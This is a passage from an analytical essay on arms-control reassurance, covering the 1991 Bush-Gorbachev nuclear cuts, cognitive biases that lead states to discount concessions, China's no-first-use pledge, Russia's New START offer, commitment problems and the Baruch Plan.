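| Tactical weapons at sea | Remove them from surface ships and attack submarines; destroy many and store the rest | Remove them from surface ships and multipurpose submarines; destroy some and store the rest |
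| Long-range forces on alert | Stand down all strategic bombers and the missiles due to go under START | Stand down heavy bombers and 503 missiles |
| New weapons | Cancel two mobile missile programmes and a short-range missile for bombers | Stop work on a small mobile missile and a short-range missile for bombers |

Gorbachev went further than Bush in some respects. He promised to keep only 5,000 long-range warheads, instead of the 6,000 that START allowed, and to stop nuclear tests for a year. *Anatoly S. Chernyaev Diary* includes a Soviet summary, from the papers of Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, that adds a plan to cut the armed forces by 700,000 people in five years and says the Soviet effort surpassed the American one. Some of the Soviet effort was smaller than it seemed, because the 503 missiles included some that the Soviet Union had already deactivated, according to a declassified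 American assessment reposted by The Black Vault as *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative*.

Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties*, call the 1991 exchange a striking example of reciprocal unilateral measures, in which each side acts without a written obligation to the other. They distinguish Osgood's GRIT from conditional reciprocity, in which a state names the response it wants and waits for it. Bush combined parts of both by naming the response he wanted but not waiting for it.

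Bush mainly wanted to make Soviet nuclear weapons safer. In August, hard-line officials had held Gorbachev in Crimea for three days while they tried to seize power, and the civilian leadership had lost control of the nuclear arsenal. The coup failed, but the Soviet Union was breaking up, and the Americans worried about who would end up with its warheads. Bush said publicly that he did not think the coup had made a nuclear attack on America more likely, but that Soviet weapons could be handled and dismantled more safely. If Moscow copied his cuts, it would gather its tactical warheads into central stores and destroy many of them.

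The American cuts were also fairly easy to make. The federal deficit was about 200 billion dollars and growing, and Bush wondered whether he could save money while showing that he recognised "there was a new world out there". The navy was already interested in removing nuclear cruise missiles from its surface ships, and Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, privately called one of the cancelled missiles "a terrible program". The Gulf War had shown how much the United States could do with precise conventional weapons. The main doubts came from the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, whose staff thought tactical weapons based abroad were essential for reassuring allies.

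### Why Moscow matched the cuts

Chernyaev wrote in his diary that many senior political and military officials doubted that the American proposal was genuine, and that others had to persuade them to respond positively. The diary is better evidence than a memoir because he wrote it at the time, but he supported the cuts and may have exaggerated the obstacles.

Money may have helped to persuade the doubters. Vitaly Kataev, a Central Committee official who dealt with the arms industry, estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles, a significant part of the military budget. But he made this estimate on 16 October, 11 days after the speech, so it does not show what officials had in mind when they agreed. A proposal to scrap all the country's nuclear bombers could have saved much more. Chernyaev records that the leadership seriously considered it, but that the defence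 minister, Yevgenii Shaposhnikov, a former air force officer, refused.

Fear of losing control of the warheads could also have led Moscow to consolidate them, whatever it thought of Bush. Bidgood and Revill found no clear evidence on whether this fear influenced the Soviet response.

Gorbachev seems to have taken Bush at his word. But he had told Bush in 1989 that he no longer considered the United States an enemy, so he probably had little fear left for the offer to remove. His colleagues were more afraid, and they accepted the cuts while still doubting American motives. Neither case is good evidence that an American concession made Soviet leaders less afraid.

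The Americans had their own doubts. In a paper of November 1991, reproduced by the Center for History and New Media at George Mason University, the CIA calculated that Gorbachev had pledged to destroy almost 75 per cent of Soviet tactical warheads. It questioned whether he could do so and expected him to ask for American help. The Soviet Union dissolved the following month.

Neither leader's list provided for inspections. American satellites could show whether bombers were ready on their runways, but not how many artillery shells were in a depot. Bunn and Holloway suggest that a state can partly make up for the lack of inspections by removing and storing its warheads in ways its rival can observe. No treaty has limited tactical nuclear weapons.

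The exchange still had lasting effects. Bush announced more cuts in January 1992, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin replied the next day. The new Soviet test moratorium, unlike Gorbachev's first in 1985, helped bring about an American one. Members of both parties in Congress responded to the Soviet moratorium by proposing a halt to nuclear testing, which became law in October 1992.

### North Korea

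The American withdrawal also covered South Korea, where the United States had kept nuclear weapons since the 1950s. In December 1991 the South Korean president, Roh Tae-woo, announced that none remained. Within weeks the two Koreas agreed on a declaration renouncing nuclear weapons and the plants that make material for them. In January 1992 North Korea agreed to let international inspectors into its nuclear sites.

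North Korea had other reasons to cooperate, since it was losing Soviet support and the United States and South Korea had cancelled their large joint exercise for that year. But the inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and in March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. As in 1972, a government had responded to an American withdrawal with a promise it was not fully keeping.

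### What differed between 1969 and 1991

Relations between the two governments were much better in 1991 than in 1969, when they were only beginning to explore détente. They had worked together against Iraq after its invasion of Kuwait, and Bush had dealt with Gorbachev since 1985. Yet when American and British diplomats privately confronted Moscow about its biological weapons in May 1990, Gorbachev, who had just received Zaikov's memorandum, had told them there was no such programme. Bush went ahead with his nuclear cuts although he knew the Soviet Union was breaking the 1972 convention.

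Nixon apparently did not discuss his decision with Moscow before he announced it. In 1991 an American diplomat briefed Gorbachev in person, and Bush then telephoned him before speaking on television. Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992* describes Gorbachev as somewhat cautious but positive on the call, and notes that Bush made his calls too late for detailed consultation. Gorbachev telephoned Bush before announcing his own measures. History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016) reports that transcripts of both calls are now public.

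Private notice alone cannot explain much. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan a day before announcing his 1985 test moratorium, which was more notice than Bush gave him in 1991. The personal briefing may have helped, but six years of acquaintance may have too.

The United States made more effort to let others check its 1969 renunciation of biological weapons than its 1991 initiatives. It destroyed its biological stocks in front of reporters and let a Soviet minister into a former weapons laboratory, while the 1991 initiatives had no agreed checks. But the Soviet response in 1991 was quicker and, as far as anyone knows, more honest. Openness about the 1969 renunciation did not stop the Soviet biological weapons programme, but it may still have helped, since the public destruction of stocks gave other governments some confidence in the new treaty.

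The stage of weapons development also mattered. By 1991 both sides had largely finished modernising their nuclear forces, so they had less to lose by stopping. In 1969 the American biological programme had limited stocks and no convincing purpose, and the older Soviet programme had also stagnated. But genetic engineering was about to transform biological weapons, and Ovchinnikov could promise ones that nobody had yet built. A state has less reason to follow its rival in giving up a weapon if it expects new technology to make that weapon far more useful.

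### UNIDIR's advice and its limits

Bidgood and Revill base their advice to governments on these two cases and Gorbachev's 1985 test moratorium. They recommend discussing an initiative privately with the rival before announcing it, so that the rival is less likely to dismiss it as propaganda. They advise a state that wants reciprocation to act when both sides are at a similar stage of modernisation, build on recent successes in arms control, and choose steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse. If the state ultimately wants a treaty, they advise it to state exactly what its pledge covers, show publicly that it has kept the pledge whether or not anyone responds, and prepare for talks.

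They think nuclear initiatives are less likely to draw a response at present, because the nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals and some are enlarging them. Opportunities may return when those programmes level off. They see better prospects now in space and in biological weapons.

Bidgood and Revill accept that three cases cannot support general conclusions, and all three involved the same two countries. The favourable conditions also coincided in 1991: relations were good, Bush gave private notice, both sides had finished modernising, the cuts were large, and the Soviet economy was failing. With so few cases, nobody can tell which of these conditions produced Gorbachev's response, or whether he would have responded the same way if any one had been missing.

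The two American cases give little support to Bidgood and Revill's advice to choose costly steps. Nixon and Bush mostly gave up weapons that their own officials did not much want, and both drew a response. Costly steps may still be better at changing a rival's beliefs, as Kydd's theory predicts, but Bidgood and Revill mostly judge success by reciprocation and later agreements. Nixon's renunciation did well by that measure because it helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention, even though the Soviet Union kept making biological weapons for nearly two decades.

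In an annex to the study, Rabia Akhtar draws on relations between India and Pakistan to argue that unilateral steps may not lead to negotiated agreements. She thinks they are useful mainly because they gain time and make a rival's behaviour more predictable when tension is high.

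## Why adversaries discount concessions

Reagan dismissed Gorbachev's test moratorium as propaganda, and many Soviet officers seem never to have believed that Nixon gave up biological weapons. Both concessions were easy to doubt because neither leader gave up much. But governments also doubt rivals who give up a great deal. Kydd's theory assumes that a state can see how much its rival gave up and will adjust its trust to match. Psychologists and political scientists have found several habits of thought that make both harder.

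### Good acts from pressure, bad acts from character

When people don't know why someone acted, they often attribute the action to a lasting trait, such as greed or kindness, and overlook the circumstances. Psychologists call this correspondence bias. In the US Army War College monograph *Perceiving a Competitor*, Abbe (2026) warns that Americans tend to rely on such explanations when a rival's motives are ambiguous, while East Asian observers consider a wider range of causes.

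Concessions fail to reassure when observers explain a rival's hostile acts by its character and its friendly acts by pressure, such as a shortage of money or the observers' own firmness. An American who thought this way in 1988 would have blamed the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan on ambition and credited the withdrawal to the Afghan resistance. There was some truth in both explanations, which makes the habit hard to notice. Correspondence bias alone would not prevent reassurance, because an observer who explained everything by character would see a state scrap its tanks and conclude that it was peaceful.

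Abbe also reports that Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China, although American views may be catching up. Paying more attention to circumstances, as East Asian observers may do, might be expected to make Chinese officials judge American behaviour more generously. But it could instead give them more reasons to think that a concession was forced.

Rivals can misjudge each other in the same way. Urie Bronfenbrenner, a Russian-speaking American psychologist, visited the Soviet Union and wrote in 1961 that the distorted Soviet picture of America was "curiously similar" to the American picture of the Soviet Union.

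### A fixed belief in bad faith

John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, is the standard example of a policymaker whom no concession could reassure. The political scientist Ole Holsti analysed Dulles's public statements about the Soviet Union in a 1962 paper. He found that Dulles sometimes thought Soviet behaviour was becoming less hostile, but attributed the change to Soviet weakness or failure and did not improve his overall opinion of the country. When Moscow announced in 1956 that it would cut its forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles suggested that the discharged men might make more dangerous weapons instead. Holsti called this outlook a model of "inherent bad faith".

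In terms of Bayes' rule, Dulles behaved as if an aggressive Soviet Union under pressure was just as likely to make concessions as a peaceful one. An official who believes this and starts with a 0.4 probability that the Soviet Union is peaceful will still be at 0.4 after any number of concessions. However, Dulles made the statements Holsti uses as evidence in public, while trying to persuade Congress and the allies to keep paying for defence, so he had reason to sound more certain than he was.

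A government that feels powerful may be harder to reassure. According to *The Damocles Delusion*, people who feel that their state is powerful rely more on gut feeling and prior beliefs, and tend to exaggerate threats as a result. The evidence comes from experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites, and a large collection of American Cold War documents.

### Who changes their mind after a costly concession

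Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, tested how prior beliefs affect people's responses to costly signals. They ran two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The people most likely to change their beliefs were "those who need reassurance the least", so the signals pushed opinions further apart. Kertzer and colleagues conclude that the cost of a signal depends partly on who is looking at it, so a state needs to know something about its audience before it makes a concession.

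The gap in trust between two officials can widen even if neither is biased. In the earlier example, the officials started with different amounts of trust, and the gap grew from 0.30 to 0.42 after a concession that they interpreted identically. Kertzer and colleagues describe a different effect, which arises when people judge the signal itself differently. If the more sceptical official thinks that 9 in 10 aggressive states would make the concession, instead of 3 in 10, his trust rises only from 0.1 to 0.11. Further concessions of the same kind would take a very long time to win him over.

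Americans also seem to judge hostile and friendly military moves by different standards. In the experiment reported in *Quick on the Draw*, they saw the mobilization of a small part of an army as a credible sign of aggression, but did not see even a large withdrawal as conciliatory. This is hard to reconcile with Kydd's theory, in which a rival should always learn something from a big enough concession. The difference may be partly reasonable, since withdrawn troops can later return.

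Senders may also overestimate how clear their signals are. HKU's *Faculty members* summarises three controlled experiments by the political scientist Kai Quek, in which players could pay a cost to show their resolve. Players with more resolve were more likely to pay, as the theory predicts, but their opponents did not give way as it predicts. The experiments tested signals of resolve rather than of peaceful aims, but a government that has fought its own generals over a concession could make the same mistake and assume that foreigners know how hard the fight was.

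### Devaluing an offer because of who made it

People may think less of a proposal because their adversary made it, a tendency known as reactive devaluation. While Reagan and Gorbachev were both in office, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues asked pedestrians in the San Francisco area about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons, changing only who had supposedly proposed it. When the researchers attributed the plan to Reagan, 90 per cent thought it favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly. That share fell to 80 per cent when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and to 44 per cent when they attributed it to Gorbachev.

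Some of that 46-point gap between the two leaders may be sensible inference. Few pedestrians could have worked out which country would lose more from a given set of cuts. They could reasonably assume that Gorbachev would not propose a plan that was bad for the Soviet Union, and use his name as a clue to its contents. Someone who had already studied the plan and judged it fair would have much less reason to change their mind on learning who wrote it. The survey measured whether people thought the plan was fair, not whether they feared the Soviet Union.

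There is little evidence that governments correct for this by discussing offers in committees, where someone could point out that a plan is better than it looks. In three large experiments, Kertzer and other researchers found that groups were just as prone as individuals to reactive devaluation and similar biases. Giving the group a leader or a more diverse membership made little difference.

### What leaders and analysts notice

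In her 2014 book *Knowing the Adversary*, Keren Yarhi-Milo examined which evidence governments use to judge a rival's intentions. She studied British assessments of Nazi Germany and the Carter and Reagan administrations' assessments of the Soviet Union. Political leaders relied heavily on vivid evidence, especially their own impressions of foreign leaders, and on evidence that fitted their theories of how states behave. Intelligence agencies gave more weight to the rival's weapons and forces, which they had the staff and training to count.

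A concession may reassure one part of a government but not another. Shultz's conversations with Shevardnadze and reforms inside the Soviet Union impressed him. Analysts who counted Soviet missiles had less reason to be impressed until the missiles were gone. Gorbachev's 1988 promise to withdraw tanks gave these analysts something they could check.

Neither personal impressions of a leader nor counts of weapons are reliable evidence of a state's intentions on their own. Neville Chamberlain came home from his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938 wrongly believing that Hitler would keep his word. Counts of weapons can make a frightened state look aggressive, because both kinds of state may buy missiles.

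### Seeing the other side's point of view

Jervis argued that states get into spirals partly because they don't realise how threatening they look. If so, asking people to imagine a rival's point of view should make them less suspicious. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek tested this in surveys in China and the United States, published in 2024. People in both countries thought in the way the security dilemma describes, more so in China. Taking the other side's perspective changed which policies people supported, but often towards escalation.

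According to HKU's account of the study, perspective-taking can backfire when people feel their identity or goals are threatened. An American who thinks hard about how Beijing sees Taiwan may decide that China is frightened, or that it wants the island badly enough to fight for it. Abbe calls the problem a "perspective paradox", because competition makes accurate perception more important while also making bias worse. She recommends that officials test their assumptions by seeking out information about a rival, since officials who only imagine its viewpoint may just repeat what they already believe.

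Reminding people of facts that ought to calm them does not seem to help much either. In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) surveyed Americans and Chinese in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to think about economic ties, nuclear weapons, the difference between offensive and defensive arms, or how each side's fears feed the other's. Theorists expect all four to ease the security dilemma, but none appeared to reduce people's sense of threat easily. A survey prompt is a much weaker treatment than years of trade or an actual change in weapons, so this is better evidence about the effects of arguments than about the effects of concessions.

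Some people become more cooperative when they take a foreign leader's perspective. In an experiment reported in the Journal of Politics paper *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, Don Casler and Dylan Groves asked Americans to take the perspective of the leader of India or China, then asked about treaties on climate change or nuclear weapons. Independents and moderate Republicans became considerably more willing to support the treaty, while many others hardly changed. Supporting a treaty is different from trusting the other side, though, since a person can want a treaty because they distrust the other side.

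### How far the public resembles its leaders

Most of these experiments used ordinary citizens, who don't see secret intelligence or make decisions about war. Kertzer compared political elites with the public using 162 pairs of experimental treatments and 12 rounds of opinion surveys covering 43 years. He concluded that political scientists exaggerate the differences in how the two groups make decisions. Many of the differences in their attitudes come from the make-up of the groups rather than the elites' expertise in foreign policy.

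Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon found similar evidence in an experiment on members of the Israeli parliament. Costly signals affected how both the politicians and the public judged a state's resolve, but some politicians found the signals much more credible than others did. How far they believed them depended on their general views about foreign policy, and their political or military experience made little difference.

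Given these results, researchers can reasonably use public samples to identify biases that leaders are likely to have, but such samples are less useful for predicting how a particular government will respond to a particular concession. Officials can spend months on a decision and question their own analysts, but they also work in groups, and groups may be slower to change their minds. In a large experiment published in 2025, Kertzer and other researchers found that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, then revised them less when new information arrived.

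### When policymakers believe a rival

American officials eventually believed some Soviet concessions. Bowen (2021) argues in *Getting Your Message Across*, an archival dissertation, that they looked for signs that Soviet leaders were risking their own positions. A leader takes this risk when he offends people he depends on at home, such as the military or other elites. If the concession fails, he will suffer personally and cannot shift all the harm onto the population.

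Bowen examined nine Soviet attempts at reassurance and judged that American officials assessed five correctly and four incorrectly. Khrushchev announced troop cuts of about 1.2 million men in both 1956 and 1960, yet Bowen finds that the Americans misjudged the first and judged the second correctly, so the size of the cuts cannot explain the difference. Bowen's theory attributes it to how openly a leader has gone against powerful interests at home. But Dulles had also died in 1959, and Khrushchev had visited the United States that September, so American officials may have been readier to listen. Bowen tests his theory against explanations based on officials' dispositions and on personal meetings, and finds support for his own.

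The theory fits Gorbachev's 1988 cuts, which his generals disliked. But a leader who makes enemies at home to prove his sincerity is more likely to lose office, and his successor may not keep his promises. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, and hard-liners tried to remove Gorbachev in 1991. A rival could therefore be right to keep its weapons even if it believes the leader is sincere.

### When doubt is reasonable

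A government that discounts a concession may be biased, or it may have correctly judged that an aggressive state would have made the same offer. One way to tell is to ask what the government would have concluded if the rival had refused to make the concession.

In the earlier example, every security-seeking state would give up a certain weapon, and so would 8 in 10 aggressive ones. An official with trust of 0.4 therefore expects to see the concession with a probability of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.88. If the state makes the concession, trust rises only to 0.45. If it refuses, trust falls to zero, because no security-seeking state would have refused. Weighted by their probabilities, these two results average 0.88 × 0.45, or about 0.4. Bayes' rule always requires this average to equal the official's initial trust. An official may reasonably react more strongly to a refusal than to a concession,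 but one who treats a refusal as proof of hostility must treat a concession as at least some evidence against it.

Dulles fails this test because he would surely have counted a larger Soviet army against Moscow. Reagan's aides do better because the apparent rush of Soviet nuclear tests just before the moratorium gave them a specific reason to doubt it. Good reasons for discounting a concession concern that particular concession, and new facts could prove them wrong.

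### China's no-first-use pledge

On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China promised not to use nuclear weapons first at any time or under any circumstances. It has repeated the promise since, and in 2024 it proposed that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty make the same promise to one another. The United States has kept the option of using nuclear weapons first, partly to protect allies who fear a conventional attack.

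Adversaries discount promises of restraint because they are easy to make and nobody can verify what a government would do in a war. Breaking such a promise may hurt a leader politically, since Quek has found in experiments that leaders lose support if they enter a conflict after promising not to. But popularity would probably not be the main concern of a government considering nuclear war.

China's forces are better evidence of its intentions than its words. For decades it kept a small arsenal and stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which was adequate for retaliation but poorly suited to a first strike against the United States. China has since built hundreds of new missile silos, and the Pentagon estimates that it has more than 600 warheads and will have over 1,000 by 2030. It is also developing the ability to launch missiles after it detects an incoming attack but before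 the warheads land.

American officials can reasonably trust China's no-first-use pledge less than they once did, because a larger nuclear force that can launch quickly would be more useful for a first strike. But the build-up does not show that the pledge is false, since such a force would also help China retaliate if it feared that accurate American missiles and missile defences could leave it with almost nothing. Anyone who counts the growth of the arsenal as evidence against the pledge should also count China's earlier restraint as evidence for it, though perhaps not much, because China was poor for much of that time and may not have been able to afford more.

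In the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, Tong Zhao argues that governments should stop dismissing China's no-first-use (NFU) proposal and engage Beijing on "the core questions that determine NFU credibility". They could ask, for example, whether the pledge would still hold if an enemy attacked Chinese nuclear forces with conventional weapons, or how China stores its warheads now, and they would learn something even if Beijing refused to answer.

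### Russia's offer on New START

On 22 September 2025, President Vladimir Putin said Russia would keep to the main limits of New START for a year after the treaty expired in February 2026, provided the United States did the same and did nothing to upset the strategic balance. The treaty allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Two weeks later, President Trump told reporters the proposal sounded like a good idea, but the United States did not formally accept it. When the treaty expired on 5 February, Trump called it badly negotiated and said experts should work on a new one. Russia said it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

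American officials had good reason to infer little about Russia's aims from the offer. The United States had more spare warheads than Russia to load onto existing missiles, so even an aggressive Russia would have been glad to keep the limits for another year. The limits did not cover Russia's large stock of shorter-range nuclear weapons or some of its new long-range ones, such as a nuclear-powered torpedo. American officials also had very little trust in Russia and few ways to check its promise. Russia had suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, and there had been no inspections since 2020.

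The offer still had some value. If Russia had announced it would exceed the limits, American officials would have taken this as a sign of worse intentions, so its promise to respect them should have counted slightly in its favour. A limit that Russia keeps also reduces the number of warheads it can use, whatever its aims.

Washington could have believed Putin's offer was sincere and still not accepted it. Trump wanted a different treaty and had long said that China should take part in arms control. Some American strategists also wanted to deploy more warheads because the United States would soon face two large nuclear rivals, and an honest Russian promise would not reduce the Chinese arsenal.

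The pledge, as announced, runs until February 2027. In its first weeks, Stefanovich cautiously judged that it was holding. Satellite images can show how many silos and submarines Russia has, but not how many warheads each missile carries.

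## When the stronger side's restraint looks like a way to keep its lead

When the stronger state proposes a limit, the weaker one may suspect it of trying to stop the arms race while ahead. Putin's New START offer, by contrast, came from the side with fewer spare warheads and would have capped the United States, which had more.

A rival that distrusts the leader's restraint reasons that the leader has more weapons than it needs, so giving up a few is easy. The leader also wants the rival to accept the same limit, which would stop the rival before it could catch up. If the limit breaks down, the leader can resume faster because it has the factories, stocks and experienced staff. The rival therefore concludes that the leader is trying to make its advantage permanent.

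### Which limits keep a leader ahead

Suppose the leader has 1,000 missiles and the follower has 400, and the follower thinks it needs 300 to be sure of retaliating through the leader's missile defences. A freeze would leave the follower 600 missiles behind but still able to retaliate. If both sides cut their missiles by half, the gap would shrink to 300, but the follower would have only 200 missiles and might no longer be able to retaliate. If the leader alone cut its force to 600, the gap would shrink to 200 and the follower would keep all 400 of its missiles.

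A weaker side that can already retaliate has less to fear from a freeze. Chinese experts tend to think that Moscow got its first nuclear treaties with Washington only after it had caught up in numbers. Gallagher disagrees in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, a critique of American arms control policy. She argues that the Soviet Union of the early 1970s could reliably retaliate but was still well behind the United States in the number and quality of its weapons. A freeze is harder to accept when the weapon is new and nobody yet knows how much of it is enough.

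The stronger side can reverse its cuts much faster if it stores the warheads it removes from missiles than if it dismantles them and has to build new ones. In a 2013 speech in Berlin, President Obama proposed limiting deployed strategic warheads to about 1,000 and cutting tactical weapons in Europe through parallel unilateral steps. Gallagher thinks Obama's officials had little reason to expect Putin to accept, partly because the United States could reverse such cuts much more easily than Russia could.

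The follower's conclusion about the leader's motives is the weakest step in the argument. A leader that wanted only security would also prefer a limit that kept it ahead, so the follower has good reason not to feel reassured by the offer but little reason to become more afraid.

Some offers largely avoid this suspicion. A state can cut the forces in which it is furthest ahead, as Gorbachev did with tanks in 1988 and as Bush did to some extent in 1991 by taking nuclear cruise missiles off American ships. It can also accept a limit that binds only itself. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons did not depend on what the Soviet Union did, so it could not by itself have frozen the Soviet programme.

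Sharing the technology would remove the lead, but a promise to share later is hard to believe. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan told Gorbachev that the United States would share its missile defences once they worked. Gorbachev answered that the Americans would not even share dairy equipment. Handing over the technology at once would be more convincing, because nobody can take knowledge back, but it would strengthen a rival that turned out to be aggressive.

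### Why a sincere promise may not be enough

In Kydd's theory, states distrust each other because they lack information, which a costly signal can supply. But Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that rivals can fail to reach a peaceful bargain even when they know each other's aims perfectly. One reason is the commitment problem, in which a state may be unable to bind itself to a promise it will later have a reason to break, because no higher authority enforces agreements between states.

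Fearon compares such states to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings do not help, because one who wrongly trusts the other is killed. Osgood's series of small steps has the same limit, since it can build trust only if the state taking the steps could survive being cheated.

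Suppose two equal states dispute something worth 100, war would cost each 10, and whichever attacked first would have a 70 per cent chance of winning. Each would expect 60 from attacking first, so each would need at least 60 to keep the peace, but there is only 100 to share. If attacking first gave only a 55 per cent chance of winning, each would need just 45 and they could agree. Replacing weapons suited to surprise attack can therefore make peace possible where assurances of good intentions cannot. Fearon doubts that leaders often face the extreme case, in which no settlement would satisfy both sides. He notes that even in July 1914 they did not reason that one side would want to strike first whatever the settlement. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages make other disputes harder to settle.

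A large, rapid shift in power can create the same difficulty. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that such shifts underlie several kinds of war that scholars had explained separately, including preventive war, in which a declining state attacks before its rival becomes too strong. The declining state fears waiting because a rising power cannot credibly promise to remain benign once it is dominant, according to notes at adambrown.info on Fearon's article.

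An example with invented numbers shows why. Two states must divide something worth 100 a year for three years. If they fought now, the winner would take everything for all three years, the follower would have a 40 per cent chance of winning, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting. War is therefore worth 0.4 × 300 − 10, or 110, to the follower and 0.6 × 300 − 10, or 170, to the leader. Both would gain from a deal that gave the follower 120 over the three years and the leader 180.

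But next year the leader will have a new weapon that cuts the follower's chance of winning to 5 per cent. War over the remaining two years would then be worth 0.05 × 200 − 10 = 0 to the follower, so the leader could stop sharing without fear of being attacked. Even if the leader handed over the entire 100 in the first year, the follower would get less than the 110 it could expect from fighting at once.

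The leader's aims never change in this example, so knowing them does not help the follower. A follower that does not want to fight can refuse any limit and build the weapon itself. To prevent that, the leader has to make later exploitation impossible or not worthwhile. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) draws a similar distinction between conveying peaceful aims and removing the option of domination, and applies it to a future American lead in AI.

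The theory explains why followers worry, but it does not show that leaders will exploit every advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and did not attack the Soviet Union. A leader may hold back because of moral objections, opposition at home or drawbacks that a simple model leaves out. A follower can seldom be sure in advance that these will restrain the leader.

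### What power and a good record do to an assurance

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) tested how much a state's power and its past restraint affect belief in its promises. In March 2018, the researchers asked 1,028 Americans to advise on an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus. China said it wanted peaceful relations but threatened "active measures" if the United States refused.

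The researchers randomly told respondents that either China or the United States had military superiority in the region. They also said that China had settled a similar dispute with Vietnam five years earlier and had since either kept to the deal or pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then judged whether China would challenge American forces if the United States refused China's demand, and whether it would do so even if the United States agreed.

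Chinese superiority raised the credibility of the threat by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale and lowered that of the assurance by about 0.2. A record of restraint towards Vietnam made the assurance more credible by about a third of a point, had no clear effect on the threat's credibility, and made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist the demand. The researchers found no sign that the effect of a good record depended on China's strength.

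Cebul and colleagues think US power helps explain why American threats so often fail. Pauly argues similarly in *The Art of Coercion* that strong states often fail because their targets expect punishment even if they comply. The experiment supports this only in part. Superior power weakened China's assurances, but on balance it made respondents less willing to resist, because the threat gained more credibility than the assurance lost.

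The study also concerned a demand, whereas a state offering restraint need not demand anything. Its respondents learned from a neutral account that China had kept its deal with Vietnam, but real governments argue about whether their rivals have kept their promises. Before Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003, the United States assured him that it would not press for his overthrow. Eight years later, under a different president, it intervened militarily against him. Cebul and colleagues say that the United States "arguably" broke its word.

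A good record may ease the commitment problem if the leading side values it and would lose something by spoiling it. A record that shows only modest past aims gives that side no reason to hold back once it is stronger.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission under which an international authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activities. Once effective controls were in place, the United States would give up its atomic monopoly, dispose of its bombs and share its atomic secrets, according to a summary posted online by ICAAD, a human rights group. Baruch also insisted that no state should be able to veto punishment for breaking the rules. Although he was proposing a treaty rather than unilateral reassurance, the plan is a good test of the suspicion that the stronger side uses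 restraint to keep its lead, because only the United States had any bombs to give up.

Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on atomic weapons. His draft treaty would have required all finished and unfinished bombs to be destroyed within three months, according to Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021), an account sympathetic to the Soviet side. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before the international authority was set up. It argued that talks could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts. That July, Gromyko told a private meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association report *ATOMIC ENERGY CONTROL*.

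Each side's plan would have made the other take the early risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and put its atomic work under foreign control while the United States still had bombs. If the plan had collapsed halfway, the Americans would have kept their weapons and the Soviet Union would have lost years of work. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

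Soviet leaders had some reason to suspect that the Americans wanted to keep their lead. Gallagher notes that the committee whose report preceded Baruch's plan saw an international agency as the only effective way to manage atomic technology. But a much larger group of American policymakers and experts wanted to benefit from nuclear superiority for as long as possible.

That October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, publicly condemned the plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly. His cables to Stalin, which the historian David Holloway examines in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, focus more on how the Soviet position looked. In November Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals because they left out international control, and he suggested adding inspection bodies under the Security Council. Stalin agreed two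 days later. A Soviet scientific adviser had warned in October that Moscow's position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether.

In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Some 40 years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin had understood that Truman would not give up his either. Gromyko was recalling this in old age, but his account fits the dates, and a remark by another Soviet diplomat, Arkady Sobolev, supports it. OSTI's *international control*, an American government history, reports that Sobolev privately told one of Baruch's aides that the Soviet Union was not interested in the proposals.

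Stalin probably did believe that the Americans meant to keep their bombs. Accusing them of this also gave him a respectable reason to reject a plan that would have stopped his own programme. A fairer order of steps would have answered his public objection but probably would not have changed his decision.

### Missile defence in Europe

In September 2009 Obama cancelled his predecessor's plan to put ten long-range interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic. He replaced it with a four-phase system of smaller interceptors aimed mainly at Iranian missiles. Russian leaders welcomed the change at first but then objected to the later phases, especially the fourth, which would have added an interceptor with some ability to stop long-range missiles. In March 2013 the administration cancelled that phase too.

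Obama replaced the system in 2009, and in 2013 he cancelled the fourth phase of its replacement to put more long-range interceptors in Alaska. Neither decision gave up much of the American lead. Gallagher points out that Russia considered the Alaskan interceptors just as much of a problem.

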